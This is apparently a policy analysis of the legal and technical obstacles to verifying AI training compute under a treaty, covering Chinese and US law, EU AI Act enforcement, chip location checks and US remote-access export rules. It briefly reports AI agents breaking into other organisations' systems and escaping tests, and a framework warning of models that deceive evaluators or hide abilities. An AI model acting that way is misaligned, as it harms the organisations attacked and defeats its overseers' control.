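An inspector might want to send a training segment to a neutral data centre in a third country. China's Data Security Law requires ministries and regions to draw up catalogues of "important data", and the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store such data in China. To send it abroad, they must show a business need and undergo a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China also requires the assessment for other companies' important data. It treats remote access from abroad as an export, so the inspector could not avoid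 the assessment by reading the logs from Geneva.

A hash would hardly qualify as important data. The weights might, if the developer trained the model on sensitive material. TC260 notes that sensitive information in training data remains hidden in a model's parameters and can leak from them. A developer that unlawfully sends important data abroad can be fined up to 10 million yuan. If the neutral centre were in mainland China, the segment could reach it without a security assessment.

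### What Chinese regulators already inspect

Chinese officials have some of the powers they would need to do the inspecting themselves and report the results. Under interim measures on generative AI that took effect in 2023, regulators can examine training data, its labelling and the algorithms, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. But the measures apply only to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company trains for its own researchers. The Central Military Commission makes separate rules for military data.

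China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but those logs record network operations and security incidents, so they would not show what a training run computed. The law also lets regulators use information they obtain through cybersecurity work only to protect cybersecurity, and it requires them to keep trade secrets confidential. They would probably need a new legal power to pass a developer's records to a treaty agency.

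The TC260 framework goes further than the binding rules, but it is only advisory. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), specialist bodies, research institutes and companies drafted it under the CAC's guidance, and the committee released it on 14 September 2026. It warns of models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or break out of test environments, and of AI that improves itself faster than people can control. Zhao says it asks developers to validate safety during training. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that it recommends giving each AI agent a unique identity and only the permissions its task needs, and requiring human approval for high-risk actions.

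None of this gives outsiders a right to enter. The framework criticises closed models because their safety mechanisms are hard for outsiders to audit, but Zhao notes that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to follow training. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea that Anthropic supports. An international inspector at a Chinese developer would therefore have more continuous access than Chinese law now gives any independent Chinese evaluator.

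### At the gate in Virginia

The first obstacle for the inspector in Virginia is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business who had turned away a federal safety inspector with no warrant. A foreign inspector would enter on the American government's authority, so the same rule would probably apply. A treaty could not override it, because no international agreement frees the government from the Constitution. The usual authority for that principle is Justice Hugo Black's leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957).

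The warrant requirement is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because in *Barlow's* the Court accepted administrative warrants. A judge can issue one without any suspicion of wrongdoing if the government chose the business under a neutral plan, and a yearly visit to every declared data centre would meet that test. Officials can skip the warrant in a few closely regulated industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. In the same case, the Court struck down a rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A data centre's owner could make the same argument about its logs.

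Logs may also contain customers' messages, which the United States protects with a law similar to Article 36. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that store messages for the public from giving their contents to foreign governments. Since 2018 the American government has been able to sign agreements that let trusted countries request such data directly from the companies, and it has signed them with Britain and Australia. It is unlikely to sign one with China, so the treaty's inspectors would need either a new exception or an inspection method that never showed them the messages.

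An engineer in Virginia could decline to talk. If the treaty made some training runs a crime, the Fifth Amendment would protect an engineer whose answers might be incriminating, unless the government promised not to use them in a prosecution. An employer might sue an engineer who did talk. American law protects people who reveal trade secrets when confidentially reporting a suspected crime to federal, state or local officials, but this protection does not cover reports to international inspectors.

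An inspector who secretly copied the weights for a foreign government could face up to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, unless the treaty granted immunity. The US government may have to compensate a company that it forces to disclose trade secrets, because the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

A warrant would not give a foreign inspector access to a classified American facility. Foreign nationals are generally not eligible for an American security clearance, and the government decides for itself which secrets to share with other states. A developer that does classified work in the same building as its commercial training would have to separate the two before an inspection.

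### The law that admits chemical inspectors

Congress faced most of these problems with chemical plants, and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 is the best available model for an AI law. The federal government must give the owner written notice, normally within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. It then asks for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine visit to a declared plant. A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause to suspect a violation.

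An FBI agent accompanies every visit. The Act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from attending, so that a visit about chemical weapons does not turn into a search for other offences. An AI law would need a similar rule, since developers facing copyright lawsuits would worry about who else might see their training data. The Act also excludes financial, personnel and research data unless the convention requires them. Congress could not copy that exclusion unchanged, because nearly everything in a frontier training log is research data.

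Owners can sue the United States if OPCW inspectors cause them losses by revealing trade secrets. That right helped to reassure chemical companies, but extending it to AI companies could cost taxpayers billions of dollars after one leak. Congress might accept the risk more readily if inspectors received only hashes and test results.

The warrant for challenge inspections is the weakest part of the model. Satellite images of cooling towers may prove that a data centre exists, but not that anyone inside it is breaking a rule, and the US government may be unwilling to show a judge its secret intelligence. The convention lets a host take account of its constitutional limits on searches. China could fairly complain about the same clause in an AI treaty, because Beijing could order a Chinese site to open, while an American one would open only if a judge agreed.

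Congress was also slow. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, passed the implementing Act in October 1998 and received its first inspection of a commercial plant in May 2000. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 over a similar three-year delay. To avoid such a delay, Congress would need to pass the implementing law when the United States joins the treaty.

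### When showing something counts as exporting it

The visit could violate American export controls even with a warrant and the owner's consent. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. Release can occur through conversation or through visual inspection that reveals the technology. An engineer who shows controlled code to a Chinese inspector has therefore exported it to China.

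Whether the engineer needs a licence depends on the control list, whose coverage of AI has changed. The Commerce Department added the weights of the largest closed models in January 2025 and dropped the rule in May. An American order addressed model exports again in June 2026.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover what an inspector would want to check. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the most capable models would need licences for key checkpoints, source code and training-optimisation technology, as well as for finished weights. Checkpoints are saved copies of the model from which a verifier would repeat a segment of training.

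The draft is not yet law, but The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) lists what triggers registration: selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, transferring ownership or control of it to a foreign party, or anything else the commerce ministry specifies. An inspection would not fall under any of the first three.

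It is less clear whether the final controls would apply. China's technology-export rules cover transfers through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation, and an arms-control visit is not obviously any of these. But the Export Control Law of 2020 also covers the supply of controlled items to foreign organisations and individuals, much like the American deemed-export rule. If China moved model technology to a list under that law, showing a checkpoint to an inspector in Inner Mongolia would probably need a licence.

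Licensing each visit would make inspections too slow. Chinese officials have 30 working days to consider an application to export restricted technology, far longer than the hours or days that inspection treaties usually allow. Some models could not be licensed at all. Jincheng Tongda & Neal report that the draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data", a category above important data that includes data on national security and the lifelines of the economy. Inspectors could check those models only if China excluded treaty visits from the prohibition.

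### What each country would have to enact

No government has published a list of the exemptions that AI inspectors would need. The table infers one from the laws above.

| Step | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Ratification by the Standing Committee, and a Chinese agency with power to open the site | An act of Congress with procedures for consent and warrants |
| Talking to staff | Protection from secrecy and espionage charges for answers within the treaty's terms | Protection from trade-secret lawsuits, and limits on using answers in prosecutions |
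| Viewing logs | A standing approval under Article 36 | An exception for stored messages, or checks that never reveal them |
| Taking a copy out | An advance security assessment for agreed types of record | A licence exception for agreed types of record |
| Showing checkpoints and code | An exclusion from the export catalogue | A rule that treaty inspection is not a deemed export |

The export exemptions would be the easiest for both governments to draft. American regulations already contain a licence exception for items that the IAEA and the OPCW need for official inspections, and the Commerce Department could add an AI agency to it. China's draft proposes automatic licences for some exports, including those involving open-source AI, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026). China could add treaty inspections as another category,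 with a separate exclusion for models trained on core data.

A broad exemption would be dangerous, because a government could use its inspectors to collect technology it is not allowed to buy. Each country could limit the exemption to named inspectors and the records listed in the treaty, and forbid the agency from passing anything on to member governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would not meet the last condition, because it requires the agency to share information with the United States and China.

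The two governments could quickly grant most of the export and data exemptions by administrative order. But they could also withdraw them overnight and shut out the inspectors without formally leaving the treaty, so each side would have good reason to insist that the other put its exemptions into a statute.

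## Can a state report its training compute without opening its networks?

Reporting avoids most of these legal problems because no foreigner has to enter a data centre or read anything on its servers. The developer calculates a few figures and sends them to an authority, which it could do by post. A full compute report would fit on two pages. It would name the developer and the owner of the chips, list the sites and the number of chips at each, give the total operations in the training run, and describe how the developer protects the weights from theft.

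An honest developer can easily work out its total training compute. It can multiply the number of chips by their average speed and the length of the run, or use the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. The European Commission's guidelines allow either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

### Who has to report today

No treaty yet requires states to report training compute to an international body. Existing duties apply to developers, who report to regulators, and some of these duties use compute only as a threshold.

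| Rule | Threshold | What developers report | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Models: more than 10²⁶ operations. Clusters: more than 10²⁰ operations per second | Training activities, security measures, who holds the weights, safety tests; location and total power of clusters | Commerce Department | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Proposed US rule, September 2024 | The same totals | Current and planned runs and clusters, every quarter | Commerce Department | Not adopted before the order fell |
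| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification within two weeks; documents on compute, training time and energy use | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, risk summaries, serious incidents | The public and the state's emergency office | In force since January 2026 |
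| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, serious incidents | The public and the state's financial regulator | Takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government demand information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department's proposal would have made reporting routine and required companies to include training runs they planned to start within six months.

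The order's threshold for clusters was high. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster needed about 100,000 chips to reach 10²⁰. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on fewer than 20,000.

California and New York kept the figure of 10²⁶, but use it to decide which developers must follow their safety rules. A developer has to estimate its total to know whether the laws apply, but it doesn't have to tell either state the total. The US government appears to have no general rule that would give it the national figure a treaty might require. The EU's AI regulator has the clearest legal right to an American developer's compute figures.

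The EU's thresholds are lower. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a copy of a Commission announcement, gives 10²³ FLOP as the threshold for a language-generating model to count as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and the developer must notify the Commission. The Commission tells developers to give notice when they know they are developing such a model, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

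China has no known general requirement for developers to report training compute. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment, but these procedures mainly cover training data and model output. The Chinese state could still infer a good deal about training compute from other information. Its energy rules require a review of new projects that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an amount that a data centre with 30,000 AI chips uses in about five days.

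### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, seen from outside

Suppose a developer reports a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 30,000 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but the developer gets 40% of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

- Speed of the cluster: 30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- Length of the run: 10²⁶ ÷ (1.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days
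- Power, at 1.4 kilowatts a chip including servers and cooling: 30,000 × 1.4 kW = 42 megawatts
- Electricity for the whole run: 42 MW × 96 days ≈ 97,000 megawatt-hours

An outsider could check some of these figures without the developer's help.

| Figure in the report | Outside evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 chips | Sales and customs records | Whether the owner resold them, moved them or has others |
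| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | The manufacturer's specifications | Which number format the developer used, since many chips run about twice as fast with shorter numbers |
| 42 megawatts | Electricity records, and cooling equipment in satellite images | How much of the power goes to other machines |
| 96 days | Daily electricity records | Whether the chips trained one model or several, or served customers |
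| 40% of peak speed | None | Everything |

The last row matters most. An outsider who had confirmed every other figure would still calculate a total of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP assuming 30% of peak speed, and 1.25 × 10²⁶ assuming 50%. The threshold of 10²⁶ lies between the two, so the outsider couldn't tell whether the developer had crossed it.

Outside evidence is better at exposing large lies. If the developer claimed to have done only 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips in those 96 days, that would mean they ran at 4% of their peak speed, which is implausibly low for a developer that bought 30,000 of them. However, the developer could say that the chips spent the rest of the time answering customers' questions, and the verifier would need access to the site or its logs to disprove that.

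Customs records can also reveal chips that nobody has reported. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that far exceed what a country's declared data centres need and having banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. They point out that economists have used energy consumption in a similar way to question China's official growth figures. A state could get around these checks by making its own chips, relying on older ones or buying through shell companies. It could also build the data centre inside a power plant, where outsiders would find it hard to separate the centre's electricity use from the plant's output.

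### How to stay under the threshold

Splitting the run across sites makes outside checks much harder. If the developer put the 30,000 chips in five buildings, each would hold 6,000 chips and draw 8.4 megawatts, which is below the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably find a data centre. The training would probably take longer, because data would have to travel between the buildings.

Splitting a training run across five sites would not change the developer's legal duty to report, since the American and European thresholds count all the operations used for a model, wherever the chips are. But a dishonest developer could report the run as five unrelated smaller jobs, each of which would look plausible from outside.

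A more efficient algorithm can keep a powerful model below the threshold without cheating. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That is less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, yet DeepSeek reported better results on most of the tests it ran. DeepSeek-V3 is well below the EU's threshold for notification, which Llama exceeds.

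If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate cited earlier, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two years. Lowering the threshold to keep up is easier for reports than for inspections, because each additional developer has to fill in a form rather than host foreign inspectors.

### Brussels questions American developers

The EU AI Act gives the best current evidence of what happens when one jurisdiction demands information from another's developers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The most important frontier developers it covers are American.

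Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request documents and other information that it needs to check compliance. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and demand access to do so. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a developer risks these fines if it ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation.

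Access under Article 92 can go much further than any compute report. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows access to the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, if the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A government that cares about network sovereignty would find this last power very hard to accept from a foreign regulator.

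None of this lets European officials enter a data centre in Virginia without American consent. The Commission relies on the developer's wish to sell in Europe, where it can restrict a model's availability. In urgent cases it can do so before opening formal proceedings. It has little power over a developer that never offers a model in the EU, or a foreign army that trains one for itself. The EU's powers depend on its market, so countries with smaller markets couldn't easily copy them.

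### The first requests and the replies

Before its enforcement powers applied, the EU depended on companies to offer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in spring 2026. The Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without reaching an agreement on access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

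The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the earlier date fits better because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

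One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to the news site Arab48. A Chinese developer might need Beijing's approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law before answering from records stored in mainland China, if officials there treated the AI Office as foreign law enforcement.

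Lawyers describe the legal force of these requests differently. Mondaq calls them binding. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, says they were titled "Simple request for information", a term that elsewhere in EU law often means a company may decline to answer. The title probably matters less here, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and makes no exception for simple requests.

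The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The companies answered the first questions. On 6 November the Commission asked them for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe, the technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

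In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the Act doesn't cover these incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. The dispute matters for compute reporting because a treaty on training would have to cover models that a developer never releases, and a treaty with the EU's exemption would miss them.

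So far, neither company has publicly refused to answer the demands. But Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission still had no overall picture, had learned of some incidents from the press, and believed that developers did not always know what their own agents were doing. Compute should be easier to report than agents' behaviour, since a developer has to reserve and pay for the chips. The AI Office has limited capacity to check the answers, however. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office*.

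### What Washington objects to

The American government had objected to European technology rules long before these requests. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump said that foreign governments were extending their authority over American technology companies, and that their digital taxes and regulations violated American sovereignty. He also complained that such rules exposed sensitive American information to potentially hostile foreign regulators. China makes a similar argument against foreign laws that extend into its territory.

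The argument intensified in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expected the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions further.

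These statements concerned fines and regulation in general, and they do not show that Washington would refuse to exchange compute figures. American developers also do not all side with Washington against Brussels. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta did not. The US government would object most if Brussels fined an American company over its training, and least if the company only had to report a number to an American official.

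### Reporting through a national regulator

Under an international agreement, each developer could report its training compute to its own country's regulator, so Chinese companies would report to Beijing and American ones to Washington. Each regulator would then add up the figures and pass on a national total.

States already report in this way on other subjects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies give their figures to a national authority, which sends declarations to the OPCW, including national totals for certain chemicals. Similarly, EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use each year to a European database, often through a national authority, and the Commission publishes only aggregated results. Data centres used exclusively for defence are exempt.

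Very little of the sovereignty objection applies to such a system, because only a short list of numbers leaves the country. A state could still object that others had set the threshold, and it might consider even its national total a military secret. But a total that doesn't name the sites is much less useful to an enemy than a map of them.

A total by itself proves very little because it doesn't show how much compute each training run used, which a verifier needs to know. Suppose an agreement banned single runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a country reported that its developers had used 3 × 10²⁶ in a year. They might have stayed within the limit by training thirty models with 10²⁵ each, or broken it by training one model with 2.5 × 10²⁶ and several small ones.

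The regulator could fix this part of the problem by reporting the number of runs in each size range. It could also send a hash of each developer's full report with the totals. In a later dispute, the state could then hand over the original report and prove that nobody had altered it.

Neither method proves that the original figures were true. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society organisations and their supporters argue that the EU's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about compute. The Commission at least has some independence from the companies it regulates, but under an international agreement, the government passing on the total might be breaking the rules itself, and it could order its regulator to leave out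 a secret military project.

Supporters of reporting can answer that even a false report is useful to the other side, because it commits the government to a specific claim. If satellites later found a large data centre missing from the report, the government would have to explain the omission. This works best if the report lists sites. If it gives only a national total, the government could claim that the total already included almost any data centre that was found.

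States could also compare their figures with one another. If an exporting country's regulator reported how many AI chips the country had sold to each importer, each importer should report roughly the same number. The OPCW compares declared imports and exports of chemicals this way, and the two figures often differ, frequently because countries count differently. Chips would be easier to count than chemicals. But the comparison can't cover chips that a country makes for itself, so it would become less useful for China as Chinese production grew.

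## May one state monitor chips in another state's data centres?

Sales figures show where a chip first went, but not where it is now or who is using it. The United States, whose companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, has begun to ask for this information as a condition of sale. No treaty gives it a right to know what happens in a Malaysian or Chinese data centre, so it relies on its power to decide who may buy more chips.

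### How a chip can show where it is

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, described a simple method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). Each chip holds a secret key. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The signature identifies the chip, the random number shows that the reply is fresh, and the server times the exchange.

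Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a signal within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore signals a chip and gets a reply in five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. That range includes the data centres of Johor, in southern Malaysia, but not mainland China. A reply from a chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre and about 13 by radio, which is 50% faster.

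The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the true distance is usually well below the maximum implied by the reply time. With several servers, the method can locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, though it may not be near a border, and it is usually not enough to identify the building.

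A smuggler could extract the key and use it on a computer in Johor to sign for a chip in China, so the key has to be very hard to extract. Unplugging the chip is easier than extracting its key. A chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled, broken or switched off, and somebody would have to visit the data centre to find out which.

The timing doesn't show what work the chip is doing or who ordered that work. A data centre in Johor could rent every chip to a Chinese AI company and pass every check. Together, though, the results of regular checks would be valuable because they would give the seller a rough map of its customers' AI capacity.

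### Beijing summons Nvidia

In July 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it could resume sales of the H20, a reduced-performance chip the company had designed for China under earlier American export rules. On 23 July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. Eight days later China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" risks in the H20.

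The CAC pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would allow remote control.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, went further on 5 August. He wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches and should never have them, because hackers could exploit any permanent control that the owner couldn't remove. He rejected others' comparison of such controls to the feature that finds a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses that feature and can turn it off.

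The CAC's suspicion was reasonable even though its accusation lacked evidence. A location check only needs the chip to sign a number, and doesn't require a way for a foreigner to switch it off. But both functions depend on code that the manufacturer controls, and a buyer can't easily confirm that the code does only what the manufacturer says. China could also cite a Reuters report from that August that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China.

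That December Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location by timing its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips. It described the software as an optional service for data centre operators who wanted to monitor their own chips, and said it could read information but not change how a chip worked. This fits Reber's distinction, since the customer installs the software. However, if Washington made the software a condition of export, it would no longer be optional in practice.

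The Chip Security Act would do roughly that. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version the same month. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Sellers would have to report credible signs that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or tampered with. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

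### Asking about remote users

Location checks cannot identify a chip's users, so American regulators have started to ask sellers about those users. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 15 January. It lets American exporters apply to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips, which BIS had presumed it would refuse to license.

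The exporter must list any intended remote users that are based, or have a parent company based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. It must also describe how the buyer will screen its customers and physically protect the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on those chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. An American regulator could therefore influence what happens to a Chinese company's model inside China.

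A Chinese cloud company might need its government's permission under Article 36 of the Data Security Law to supply such a list. The list would go first to a private seller, but everyone involved would know it was meant for BIS.

The United States also takes a share of the sales. Mondaq (2026) explains that a 25% tariff on chips passing through the country effectively carries out President Trump's plan to collect a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales to China. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States first because an independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment before export. A condition of sale that raises money for the seller's government as well as protecting its security is harder to present as neutral verification.

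### The 758th chip

The January rule left a large gap because a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could often rent them in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

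The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

TPP measures a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works with. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the formula doubles the peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, because each step contains two operations, and multiplies the result by the number of bits. The rate is in trillions per second. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

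- TPP of one H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832
- Chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

It therefore takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold, but fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. The National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough.

At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need about four years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B. But they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in under six weeks. They would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of what satellites can reliably detect. The United States could not enforce this threshold by satellite, so the rule relies on sellers to question their customers.

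BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain the checks a foreign data centre has made on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the supplier must presume that the sale needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt. In effect, this is compute reporting through private contracts, in which an American company collects the information and BIS can demand it.

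An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips across several buildings. The rule adds up the access at "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. Two sites would not count as linked just because the same company owns them, but they probably would if a cloud service moved customers' jobs between them.

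The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a data centre customer from an unrestricted country can still trigger the licence requirement if the supplier has reason to know that the customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not explain how BIS would confirm that the chips were running only such systems.

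The rule does not cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could rent 758 H100s in Virginia without a licence under this rule, but the same contract in Johor would need one if the supplier knew about it.

### What happens to chips already in place?

Foreign data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027, after which the data centres may face future export restrictions. If the owner of a foreign data centre starts giving restricted companies more than the permitted amount of computing power after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips have not moved.

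WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), doubts that BIS has the legal authority for these measures. American export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority. Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but it has not become law.

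BIS also claims that part of the ban dates from 2023, when a rule restricted sending chips abroad "for" a company based in China. It now says the rule always covered data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review ridicules the claim as an attempt to pretend that the ban had always existed. The criticism is persuasive, because a company that followed BIS's published advice on cloud services could now have a violation to report.

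### Malaysia says it will comply

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers these countries likely routes for diverting chips to China. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where transactions involving only certain preapproved entities are exempt. In the first five countries, buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can buy chips without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs.

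The rule targets countries as well as companies. According to Legal 500, BIS will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or by downgrading their export-control status.

Malaysia has a lot to lose. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that some of those projects depend on demand from Chinese companies. The bank CIMB estimates that the rule could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, according to the Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That would be noticeable but far from ruinous for an economy that grew by 5.5% in the latest quarter.

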